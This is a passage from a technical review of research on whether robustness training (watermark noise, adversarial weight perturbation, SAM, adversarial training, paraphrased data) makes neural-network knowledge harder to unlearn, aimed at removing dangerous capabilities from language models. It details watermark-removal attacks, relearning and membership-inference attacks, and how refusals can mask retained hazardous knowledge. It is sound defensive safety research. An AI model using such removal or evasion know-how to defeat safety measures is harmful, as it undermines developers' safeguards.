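Two checks test for the watermark. The ordinary check counts how often the model gives the planted response. The noise-averaged check adds fresh noise to the weights of many copies of the model and takes the median of their watermark accuracies, so it requires access to the weights.

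The researchers proved a guarantee for the noise-averaged check. Let *h*₅₀(*w*) be the median accuracy of the noisy copies around weights *w*, and let *h*_q(*w*) be the accuracy at percentile *q*. For any change δ to the weights that is shorter than ε,

*h*₅₀(*w* + δ) ≥ *h*_q(*w*), where *q* = Φ(−ε/σ).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ(−1) is 0.159. So if ε = σ = 1, the median accuracy under noise after any change shorter than 1 is at least as high as the 15.9th percentile was before it.

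The proof works because changing the weights shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. A shift of one standard deviation can raise the share of copies below the original 15.9th percentile of accuracy from 15.9% to at most 50%, so the median accuracy cannot fall below that percentile.

The table shows this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each size of weight change, the last column gives the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures after the most damaging change the researchers could find.

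| Size of weight change (ε) | Percentile used in the bound | Guaranteed watermark accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after a damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.4 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 21.2 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 15.9 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 11.5 | 5% | 56.1% |

The guarantee covers weight changes large enough to seriously harm the classifier if chosen for that purpose, but these changes are tiny compared with the noise. In a network with a million weights, noise with σ = 1 typically moves the weights a distance of about 1,000, while the guarantee ends soon after a distance of 1. The proof has to allow for a move in the worst possible direction, which random noise almost never takes.

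Fine-tuning soon moves the weights outside the guaranteed range. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it moved the CIFAR-10 classifier's weights a distance of 2.85 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Bansal and colleagues estimate that the weights would pass a distance of 1 after a third to a half of an epoch. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the results after 50 epochs. At that point, the noise-averaged check still found the watermark 100% of the time, but the ordinary check found it only 9.4% of the time. A watermark trained without noise scored 17.2% on the ordinary check.

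The difference between 9.4% and 17.2% is probably not meaningful. Both figures match whole numbers of pictures out of 64, so if the test used 64 pictures, the gap is only five pictures. The scores also sometimes fluctuated sharply during fine-tuning. Guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so fine-tuning had largely removed both watermarks from the model as a thief would use it, and the noise training had given no visible protection.

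The difference between the two checks is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning may have moved the model into a small region of weights where the planted response was gone, while most of the surrounding weights still produced it. An ordinary test would miss this form of suppression, but a noisy one would reveal it. Alternatively, the noisy copies may not have recognized the watermark at all. The training used the same label for every watermark picture and never showed the noisy copies ordinary pictures, so they could have scored 100% by giving that label to every picture.

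Further removal tests support this explanation. Retraining only the last layer from scratch cut the noise-averaged score to zero within 32 seconds, while the ordinary score stayed at 100%. Fine-tuning all the layers had the opposite effect and left the noise-averaged score at 96% and the ordinary score at 15%. Because the response that survived noise seems to have depended heavily on the last layer, which could easily store a general preference for one label, it looks more localized than redundant.

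Noise training did help against some attacks. In one, the thief fine-tuned the classifier on new pictures, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. The ordinary check then detected 81% of the noise-trained watermark but only 30% of the plain one. In the further tests, none of the 11 attacks hid the watermark from both checks within an hour. However, noise training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.3% to 86.0%.

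### Training against the worst nearby weights

Random noise may have failed under fine-tuning because it rarely tests the weak spots. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, found such spots in ordinary watermarks. Fine-tuning changed a network's weights by 14% of their overall size and removed most of its watermark. A change of less than 3% in the most damaging direction removed the watermark almost completely, with little effect on the network's performance on ordinary pictures.

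They therefore used adversarial weight perturbation, which resembles SAM but here protected only the watermark. At each step, they changed the weights by up to 2% in the direction that most weakened the planted response, then trained the network to give the response despite the change. They also planted watermarks with no perturbation and with the random noise training of Bansal and colleagues. The watermark was the word "TEST", planted in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows how often each version still worked on the ordinary check after different attacks, averaged over three runs.

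| Removal method | No perturbation | Random noise | Worst nearby weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 27.0% | 96.6% |
| Pruning neurons linked to the watermark | 25.3% | 27.4% | 99.6% |
| Reconstructing the trigger, then training it away | 21.0% | 19.8% | 68.6% |

Training against the worst nearby weights protected the watermark very well, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than half a percentage point. Training with random noise in the weights made the watermark easier to remove by fine-tuning than training with no perturbation in five of six comparisons, across two sets of images and three kinds of watermark. The fine-tuning started at a learning rate of 0.05, which made it a harder test than the one Bansal and colleagues used. Gan and colleagues point out that many earlier watermarks seemed resistant only because researchers had tested them with small learning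 rates.

The method worked only after the researchers corrected for batch normalization. They had first trained on watermark pictures in separate batches, so the network rescaled the activations from these pictures differently from those of ordinary ones. But a thief fine-tunes on ordinary pictures, so the training had prepared the watermark for the wrong conditions. Only 24.2% of it survived fine-tuning, less than without any perturbation. When the researchers rescaled the watermark pictures using statistics from ordinary ones, survival rose to 96.6%. With the correction but no adversarial perturbation, it was only 58.1%. A behaviour can evidently resist the changes its training simulated and still be vulnerable to others, so a developer who fails with one removal method has good reason to try a different kind.

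The pruning result is the best evidence here that such training creates redundancy. If a few identifiable neurons had carried the watermark, pruning should have removed it, as it did for the other watermarks. Gan and colleagues also found that the network's internal representations of watermark pictures covered a wider area after adversarial perturbation, and they suggest that a thief would have to work harder to move them all. But they did not look for separate parts of the network that could each produce the response alone, and the pruning method may have chosen the wrong neurons.

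Adversarial weight perturbation can also protect behaviours that a model learns late. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, added watermarks to already trained image classifiers by fine-tuning them for 20 epochs, the first five with adversarial perturbation. They then tried to remove the watermarks by resetting the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network. One watermark still worked 57.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% when they trained it without perturbation. Another worked 24.2% of the time with perturbation and 12.8% without. A classifier that had never had a watermark gave the planted responses about 7% and 6% of the time, respectively, after the same treatment.

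This matters for current language models because developers apply most of their robustness training after pretraining. But the perturbation in this experiment protected a response that the classifier was learning at the same time. Late robustness training may give less protection to knowledge that a model acquired long before.

Watermark removal also differs from unlearning in that the thief usually doesn't know which pictures trigger the planted response, and hopes that general fine-tuning or pruning will erase it. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability has a forget set and can train directly against it.

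The closest test of this in Gan and colleagues' experiments is an attack that reconstructs the trigger and then trains it away. This attack was the most effective one against the protected "TEST" watermark. When the trigger was a pattern of random noise, only 3.2% of the protected watermark survived, close to the 1.0% for the unprotected one. But 94.5% of the protected watermark survived when it consisted of unrelated pictures, which have no common pattern to reconstruct. At least some of the protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing what to remove, and a developer with a good forget set might do much better.

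### Flattening the whole model

Developers are unlikely to train a language model specifically to protect its knowledge of weapons, but they might flatten the whole model for other reasons. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied this in image classifiers and reached the opposite conclusion from the watermark studies. They report that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improves unlearning when used in either the original training or the unlearning itself, and that it leaves the forget and retain sets less entangled.

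The researchers trained classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or with versions of SAM. They then made each classifier unlearn a set of training images, such as 3,000 from CIFAR-100. The aim was to erase the influence of those images, a narrower goal than removing a capability.

Some of their comparisons change both the original training and the unlearning, so they can't isolate the effect of starting from a flatter model. The table includes only runs with identical unlearning using SGD. The score compares each classifier with one retrained without the forget set, combining accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images. A score of 100 means the two match overall, and higher is better. Adaptive SAM adjusts the perturbation to the size of the weights. The researchers used a weak and a strong version.

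| Dataset and unlearning method | First trained with SGD | Weak adaptive SAM | Strong adaptive SAM | Standard SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, gradient ascent | 82.8 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-100, random labels | 74.2 | 72.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random labels on selected weights | 76.1 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning towards fewer active weights | 62.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
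| ImageNet, gradient ascent | 83.5 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 82.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 |

These results do not show that models first trained with SAM are generally easier to unlearn. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the choice of original training method made less than a point of difference. On CIFAR-100, the effect depended on both the unlearning method and the version of SAM. The largest difference was in the direction the flat-minimum argument predicts, with gradient ascent removing much less after standard SAM. On the images that classifiers tend to memorize most, the same amount of unlearning left accuracy at 22.4% after standard SAM and 12.9% after SGD, while accuracy on the retain set was about a point lower after SAM.

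The evidence on entanglement is somewhat better for SAM. Tang and Khanna measured how much the classifier's internal representations of the forget and retain images overlapped before any unlearning. Strong adaptive SAM gave less overlap than SGD on three of four measures. The overlap within each class, for example, was 49.3 with SAM and 56.0 with SGD. This is only indirect evidence about the kind of entanglement that makes removal damaging, because two sets of images can have distinct representations but still depend on the same weights.

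The relearning tests suggest that original training with adaptive SAM has a small disadvantage. Tang and Khanna trained each unlearned classifier on the forget set again for one epoch and measured how much accuracy returned. After gradient ascent, at the lowest learning rate, accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the original training had used SGD and by 10.3 if it had used adaptive SAM. Across all their methods and learning rates, more accuracy returned with adaptive SAM in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the difference was never more than 2.4 points. Tang and Khanna instead emphasize that, in the same data, using SAM during unlearning usually made relearning less effective.

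### Does it matter what the noise protects?

These findings may be consistent if perturbation aimed at one behaviour protects that behaviour from removal, while general flatness reduces memorization and so leaves less to remove. The watermark studies support the first claim for adversarial perturbation, but not for random noise. The second claim has some theoretical support. Tang and Khanna build on an earlier proof that, in a simple two-layer network, SAM limits how much the network learns from noise in its training images.

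However, measurements on larger networks contradict the idea that SAM reduces memorization in general. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much more often a classifier labels an image correctly when its training included that image. If it is right 90% of the time when trained with the image and 30% when trained without it, the memorization score is 0.6. Training with SAM raised these scores for many CIFAR-100 images. It also made it slightly easier to tell whether an image had been in the training set, raising the accuracy of one strong attack from 82.9% to 84.1%.

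The two findings may be about different kinds of memorization. Kim and colleagues found that the increase mostly affected unusual but valid examples, such as tigers in water, rather than the most strongly memorized images, which are often just noisy. SAM might therefore discourage a network from learning noise but help it learn rare patterns. If the same holds for language models, general flatness would leave more hazardous knowledge to remove, because technical details about weapons are valid but rare in most training data.

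The curvature calculation offers a better explanation. Adversarial perturbation of the watermark flattens the loss for that behaviour alone, so a thief must do more damage to the model to remove it. SAM flattens the loss for everything, so unlearning should need larger weight changes but do about the same damage. That would explain why a fixed amount of gradient ascent removed less after standard SAM on CIFAR-100. It doesn't explain why gradient ascent did slightly better after weak adaptive SAM, or why some other methods improved. A proper test would require unlearning until every model had forgotten equally well and then comparing the damage, but Tang and Khanna ran each method for a fixed ten epochs.

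Language models can become flatter even if their developers never use SAM. Watts and colleagues report that OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLaMA-3 all use AdamW, and in their experiments AdamW models also forgot less during fine-tuning when pretraining had used a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final phase of falling learning rates. Developers usually choose these settings to get the lowest pretraining loss. Some researchers have also used SAM when unlearning language models, as in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), but they did so to make the removal last. If flatness from ordinary pretraining does hinder unlearning, it should affect harmless and dangerous knowledge alike, and the curvature calculation suggests that it would mainly make unlearning take longer rather than do more damage.

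## Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually disturbs a model's inputs rather than its weights. Image classifiers trained this way look more redundant than ordinary ones, whereas dropout made almost no difference to redundancy in the same test. But much of this redundancy may be many neurons repeating the same signals, and a developer might be able to remove a signal without finding every neuron that repeats it. The little evidence on removal itself concerns deleting training images rather than capabilities.

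### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the worst disturbed version of each example:

minimize over *w* the average, over all examples *x*, of the maximum of *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*), for all changes *d* no larger than ε.

Trainers approximate the maximum with a search called projected gradient descent. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within a distance ε of the original image.
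2. Calculate how the loss would change with each pixel, and move the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If the image is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest point within the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 using seven search steps for each image. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, so a weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. The classifiers also lost accuracy on normal images, scoring 88% when ε was 0.5 but only 47% when ε was 4. Here ε is the straight-line distance between two images if each pixel value is a coordinate.

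Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed slightly. Trainers can instead disturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Latent adversarial training goes further and disturbs the activations in a middle layer, as Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. The trainer adds the worst disturbance to *h*(*x*), the activations that an input *x* produces at that layer, instead of to *x* itself. The aim is to protect the model from failures that no known input triggers.

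Adversarial training may favour redundancy, because copying a fact across many neurons protects it against disturbance. Suppose a network detects a fact by averaging *n* neurons that each output 1 when the fact applies, and the trainer can disturb those outputs by a total Euclidean distance of ε. The most damaging disturbance lowers every output equally, which lowers the average by ε/√*n*. If ε is 1, a single neuron can fall from 1 to 0, but the average of 100 neurons can fall only to 0.9.

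However, one neuron that outputs 10 is just as safe, because the same disturbance lowers its output by only a tenth. The protection depends on the signal's length in activation space, which is 10 in both cases. This training rewards strong signals whether one neuron or a hundred carry them, so finding out which a network learns requires measurement.

### Redundancy in image classifiers

Nanda and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. As in their dropout experiments, they measured "diffused redundancy", the share of a layer's neurons they could discard at random while keeping a set fraction of the full layer's performance.

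They measured performance by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining neurons and by a similarity score between those neurons and the whole layer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both.

The adversarially trained network was more redundant by both measures. A random 10% of its neurons matched the full layer with a similarity above 0.9, while the ordinary network needed a much larger share to reach that level. Two random 10% subsets of the adversarially trained network's neurons also had a similarity of about 0.8 to each other, while the ordinary network needed 20% subsets to reach the same similarity. The results varied little between random selections, so the shared information was not concentrated in a special group of neurons.

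The difference may be partly because the adversarially trained network learned less. Diffused redundancy compares a subset of a layer with the full layer, so a network with less to store could score higher without keeping extra copies. The ordinary ResNet50 was 80% accurate on ImageNet. In tests by Carletti and colleagues, a ResNet50 trained against disturbances of the same size reached only 63%.

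The similarity score is also a poor measure of rare knowledge, because it depends mostly on the signals that vary most. Suppose a layer contains two unrelated signals with variances of 100 and 1. Removing the weaker signal leaves a similarity of 100/√(100² + 1²), or about 0.99995. If few inputs involve a dangerous capability, its signal could vary so little across a typical set of examples that removing it would hardly change the score.

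Average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes, as it did in the AlexNet ablations. When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the loss in every network they examined, so the average does not show whether a dangerous capability would be fragile or well protected.

Carletti and colleagues looked for duplicates more directly. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, in which each filter scans the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. They counted two active maps as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, even if one is stronger. The number of near-duplicates generally rose with ε, especially in networks with more capacity. Ordinary networks also had more near-duplicates when they were wider, which fits the earlier evidence that width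 by itself creates redundancy.

Some of these near-duplicates may not be copies. Suppose two maps have two positions each, one with activations of 10 and 11 and the other with 11 and 10. Their cosine similarity is 220/221, or about 0.995, because all the values are large and positive, even though one map rises where the other falls. Carletti and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more maps that are active almost everywhere in every image, and such maps can get high similarity scores in this way. They also compared maps one image at a time, so two maps that match for a picture of a dog might differ for a picture of a truck.

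Another of their experiments is more relevant to hidden knowledge. They retrained only the last layer of adversarially trained classifiers, using normal images for 15 epochs. For the classifiers trained with an ε of 4, accuracy on normal images rose from 47% to 56% on CIFAR-10 and from 27% to 40% on CIFAR-100. The earlier layers had evidently kept useful information that the original last layer did not use. Retraining also made the classifiers less robust, and accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 16% to 5%.

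A developer who judged such a network by its outputs would underestimate what it contained. The same could happen after an attempted removal, if the adversarially trained network stops using some knowledge but keeps it in its earlier layers. Carletti and colleagues did not try to remove anything, so their result shows only that this kind of training can leave usable information in a network that doesn't use it to produce its output.

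### Deleting neurons and deleting directions

If almost any tenth of a layer's neurons contains the same information, deleting neurons is a poor way to remove it. Deleting a direction may still work. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, such as all of them rising together.

Suppose a layer of ten neurons carries two signals. One signal, *s*, appears when a text concerns a dangerous subject, and the other, *t*, when it concerns a harmless one. The odd-numbered neurons output *s* + *t* and the even-numbered neurons output *s* − *t*. A classifier can find *s* by averaging the outputs of an odd neuron and an even one, and *t* by taking half their difference. In the table, *s* is 2 and *t* is 1.

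| Removal | Outputs of the ten neurons | Value of *s* that a new classifier can recover | Value of *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete neurons 3 to 10 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Subtract the average from every neuron | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting eight neurons leaves both signals intact in the other two. Later layers that still averaged all ten neurons would compute only 0.4 for *s*, so the dangerous capability might seem gone, but a little fine-tuning could restore it. Subtracting the average removes the direction in which all ten neurons rise together. Every neuron is still active, but their outputs no longer depend on *s*, and *t* is intact.

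Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that real networks partly resemble this example. They compared random neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A classifier trained on random neurons did roughly as well as one trained on the same number of top principal components once the random subset included more than about 20% of the neurons. A large enough random subset therefore captured most of the variation that any set of directions of that size could.

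A fifth of the layer's 2,048 neurons is still about 410, so a developer might have hundreds of directions to examine. One capability could occupy just a few of them, but the experiment did not look at individual capabilities.

Another of their comparisons suggests that individual neurons matter too. They trained classifiers on random projections, which combine all of a layer's neurons with random weights to produce a smaller set of numbers. If the layer's information lay in a small number of shared directions, a random projection with at least that many numbers should preserve all of it. But classifiers trained on random projections did significantly worse than those trained on randomly chosen neurons, in both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. The redundancy may therefore involve some duplication between neurons as well as shared directions, although the mixed signals may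 just have been harder for the classifiers to learn from.

The distinction affects some removal methods more than others. Ablating or pruning individual neurons should work poorly against either kind of redundancy. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once and can weaken a shared direction without first locating it. RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, also acts on whole patterns of activations. A finding that adversarially trained networks keep working after losing most of their neurons is therefore weak evidence about whether they would resist fine-tuning or RMU.

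Deleting a direction can also remove harmless signals. If the harmless signal in the example raised all ten neurons together, as the dangerous one does, subtracting the average would remove both. Adversarial training might make this overlap more common by encouraging networks to rely on simple features that many classes share. Carletti and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 image with a uniform patch of its average colour. Adversarially trained classifiers were still correct up to 18% of the time, while an ordinary one was correct 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Removing colour from such an adversarially trained network would affect many classes.

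Deleting a direction from one layer's activations only suppresses the signal, much as a ReFT edit does, because the weights in earlier layers still produce it. Deleting a direction may take less effort than deleting neurons, but it may be no harder to undo.

### Unlearning images from robust classifiers

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) is the nearest available test of removal. It applies the same unlearning method to ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. For each image in the forget set, the method finds a very small change that makes the classifier give a wrong label, then fine-tunes the classifier on the changed images with those wrong labels. This does limited damage to general accuracy because the classifier already gives these labels. But it lowers the classifier's confidence on the nearby original images, leaving it about as unsure of them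 as a classifier that had never trained on them.

The researchers made ResNet-18 classifiers unlearn a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images (the forget set), both with and without access to the remaining images (the retain set). The table compares the results for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, which the researchers reported separately. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from a classifier retrained without the forget set, so zero is ideal. The attack score measures how well an attacker can distinguish forgotten images from new ones. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and the retrained classifiers all scored about 50.

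| Measure | Ordinary, with retain set | Adversarially trained, with retain set | Ordinary, without retain set | Adversarially trained, without retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten images | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Accuracy on retained images | −0.4 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −6.8 |
| Accuracy on new images | −0.9 | +3.3 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Attack score | +0.2 | −2.9 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

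Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues summarize each case by averaging the sizes of the four differences. Without the retain set, the average was 1.94 for the ordinary classifier and 3.57 for the adversarially trained one. With the retain set, they report 0.62 and 1.02, but the 1.02 appears to be a mistake because the four differences average 1.64.

The larger average with the retain set does not indicate worse unlearning. Half of it comes from higher accuracy on new images, which is harmless. Most of the rest comes from an attack score below 50, which means the forgotten images looked even less like training images than new ones did.

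Without the retain set, adversarial training did seem to make removal more damaging. The adversarially trained classifier lost 6.8 points of accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary one, and an attacker could identify its forgotten images slightly more easily. A developer removing a dangerous capability would normally have plenty of harmless text to use as a retain set, so the first two columns are closer to that situation.

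AMUN may also work less well on robust models, because it relies on finding mistakes very close to the forgotten images, and adversarial training pushes such mistakes further away. The researchers tested this idea on classifiers made robust in a different way, by limiting how quickly the output can change as the input changes. More than 97% of the nearest mistakes were further away than in ordinary classifiers, yet after unlearning without the retain set, the attacker did no better than guessing. Distance alone evidently doesn't prevent AMUN from working.

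Even before any unlearning, classifiers with this limit revealed less about which images they were trained on. An attacker trying to distinguish training images from unseen ones scored 54 against them and 64 against ordinary classifiers. Smoother classifiers may memorize individual images less, which would make the influence of those images easier to erase. That does not help remove a capability that a model has learned as a general pattern from many examples.

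Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that AMUN is effective on robust models, and the table mostly supports this. It shows no sign of a large obstacle to unlearning, though it covers only one method, one small kind of network and randomly chosen images. A fair test for capabilities would instead make both classifiers unlearn a whole class, then check whether the class returned after brief fine-tuning.

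### When unlearning methods miscalculate

Some methods need extra terms before they work properly on adversarially trained models. These methods estimate how the weights would have differed if training had never included a particular example. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on that example, and *H* the curvature matrix summed over all the others. For a model with ordinary training, the estimate is

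new weights ≈ *w* + *H*⁻¹*g*.

Adversarial training makes this estimate unreliable, as Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023) explain in *MUter*. The worst disturbance of each remaining image depends on the weights. When unlearning changes the weights, the worst disturbances change too, and this changes the loss again. The ordinary formula holds the disturbances still, so it misses the indirect effect. MUter, the method they propose, replaces the curvature for each image with

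*H*_ww − *H*_wd *H*_dd⁻¹ *H*_dw,

where the subscripts show whether each second derivative is with respect to the weights *w*, the disturbance *d* or both.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its loss under a disturbance *d* is ½*w*² + *wd* − ½*d*². With *d* held fixed, the curvature in *w* is 1. But the disturbance that raises the loss most is *d* = *w*, and substituting this gives a loss of *w*², which has a curvature of 2. If *g* is 0.2, the ordinary formula changes the weight by 0.2, twice the correct amount of 0.1. An unlearning step that is too large can damage what the model should keep.

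On adversarially trained models, MUter came closer than six versions of earlier methods to the weights that retraining would have produced. It also preserved robustness better. Removing many images with the earlier methods clearly reduced accuracy on attacked images, while MUter's accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's.

This accuracy takes more computation. Removing ten CIFAR-10 images took 38 seconds with MUter and 15 seconds with the fastest earlier method. Retraining took nearly an hour and a half by comparison. In this limited sense, adversarial training made removal harder, but the extra work comes from the mathematics of the training objective and would arise even if the network stored everything only once. It also wouldn't affect gradient ascent or RMU in the same way, because neither uses this formula.

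MUter's results provide little evidence about removing knowledge stored throughout a network. In the tests on neural networks, the researchers trained a network on one dataset, then froze every layer except the last and fine-tuned that layer on another dataset. They unlearned only images from the second dataset, so the method never had to remove anything from the earlier layers. The main experiments compared unlearning methods on adversarially trained models and did not include ordinary models.

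Removing a capability can make a model less robust. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, showed that malicious unlearning requests can make a robust model more vulnerable to attack. Developers who unlearn a capability from an adversarially trained model therefore need to retest its defences as well as its general abilities.

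### Recognizing altered versions of forgotten images

Even when unlearning works on the exact images in the forget set, it may fail on slightly altered versions of them. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. They trained image classifiers, unlearned half the training images in one class, and then added small disturbances to the forgotten images. For each image, they compared two probabilities:

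residual knowledge = (chance that the unlearned classifier labels a disturbed copy correctly) ÷ (chance that a retrained classifier does).

If the unlearned classifier correctly classifies 60% of the disturbed copies and the retrained one 50%, the ratio of their accuracies is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned classifier still contains some trace of the forgotten image. On CIFAR-10, with a disturbance of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images left such traces.

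The amount depended on the unlearning method. Methods that only trained further on the retain set left ratios similar to those of the original classifier. Gradient ascent brought the ratio below 1, but only by making the classifier forget too much. It then misclassified about 61% of the forgotten images, compared with about 9% for a retrained classifier.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a proof that some disagreement between unlearned and retrained classifiers is inevitable. In a space with many dimensions, a small step in the right direction can reach a region of disagreement from almost anywhere if the region is large enough. The proof assumes that the two classifiers agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. Most possible inputs look like random noise, so this assumption could hold even for two classifiers that agree about nearly every photograph. The measurements on real images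 are therefore more informative.

These experiments did not compare ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training impedes unlearning or increases residual knowledge. It plausibly would, because adversarial training teaches a classifier to label the whole neighbourhood of each training image correctly, and unlearning only the image itself could leave the classifier still labelling much of that neighbourhood correctly. Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy that is roughly adversarial training in reverse, since it trains the classifier to mislabel disturbed copies of the forgotten images.

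But adversarial training would also help the retrained classifier recognize disturbed images that it had never trained on. If the training raised the two probabilities from 60% and 50% to 84% and 70%, their ratio would still be 1.2. The unlearned classifier would recognize many more of the disturbed images, but its residual knowledge would not increase.

For a dangerous capability, the example's rise in the first probability from 60% to 84% would be a problem even though the ratio stayed the same. Data deletion only requires the model to match a retrained one, but removing weapons knowledge requires it to fail on altered questions too, however well a retrained model would have answered them. Adversarial training could therefore make capability removal harder even if it appears harmless in studies of data deletion.

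### What changes in language models

Adversarial training has a different purpose in most language models than in image classifiers. It teaches a classifier to keep recognizing objects under attack, which strengthens the ability that someone might later want to remove. Language model developers mainly use it to make a model keep refusing harmful requests under attack. If this creates redundancy, it may protect the refusal behavior rather than the model's dangerous knowledge.

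Limited evidence suggests that adversarial training does not make a language model's representations more spread out. Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal behaviour in fewer directions in the activations of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model. This result may not apply to a large body of technical knowledge, because refusal is a fairly simple decision.

Nanda et al. and Carletti et al. measured only image networks, but researchers could fairly easily repeat their measurements on language models. They would need the same model before and after adversarial training, and a set of questions on one subject. They could then measure how many random neurons, and how many directions, a simple classifier needs to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If the number of neurons fell but the number of directions did not, adversarial training would have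 made the knowledge harder to remove by ablating individual neurons, without necessarily making it harder to unlearn.

Strong refusals could also make it hard to tell whether removal has worked. If a model refuses to answer questions about a dangerous subject, a tester may be unable to tell whether it still has the knowledge, and adversarial training blocks many of the prompts that would reveal this. Developers could reduce this problem by unlearning the capability and then testing for it before they train the model to refuse.

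## Varied training data: paraphrases and repetition

Developers can also make knowledge robust by varying the training text. A model that learns a fact in many wordings can recall it from prompts it has never seen, much as a model trained with dropout can recall it with some neurons missing. Few people call this robustness training, but every large language model gets some of it, because the web repeats well-known facts in many forms. In the main experiment on how this affects unlearning, teaching facts in three wordings made them harder to remove only when the model had learned all other facts in a single wording. Mixing facts together in the same text affected removal much more.

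### How varied wording changes storage

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthday and an employer. A model that had seen one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

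They also trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify someone's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the earlier words in the biography. With five varied biographies, classifiers could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name.

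Varied wording therefore seems to lead a model to store knowledge in a more orderly way, rather than scatter copies of it. However, the classifiers only showed where in a text the knowledge became available, not how many neurons or weights held it.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also got better at answering questions about the rest. A hazardous detail that appears in a single document might likewise become easy to recall because the training data presents other facts in many forms.

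### Teaching facts in one wording or three

These findings lead to two opposite predictions about unlearning. Learning a fact in several wordings might strengthen it and make it harder to erase, or might store it more tidily and make it easier to target. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested both predictions by fine-tuning three language models on invented facts, which the models could not already know. The Eval-DU+ dataset contains 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 people, and TOFU+ contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The researchers taught each fact in either one wording or three, then tried to make the models unlearn 100 facts from Eval-DU+ or 40 from TOFU+.

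They used two removal methods. One was gradient ascent, for up to 75 steps. The other, called a task vector, starts by training a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits. The change in the copy's weights shows which way to move to know those facts better, so the developer moves the original weights *w* in the opposite direction:

new weights = *w* − α(*w*_copy − *w*).

A larger α removes more. The researchers ran each method with one or three wordings of every fact in the forget set, none of them used in training.

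They measured knowledge as the average probability the model gave to the correct answer in yet another wording. Stronger unlearning lowers this score for both the forget set and the retain set. They divided both scores by their starting values and plotted the retain score against the forget score at each unlearning strength. The area under this curve is 1 if the forget score falls to zero with no loss of retained knowledge, and 0.5 if both scores fall at the same rate. For example, suppose a model still has 80% of its retain score when its forget score has halved, and both then fall to zero. If straight lines connect these points, the area is 0.65.

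The table averages the areas over the four combinations of removal method and number of unlearning wordings. Higher is better.

| Model and dataset | One wording for everything | Three for the forget set only | Three for the retain set only | Three for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
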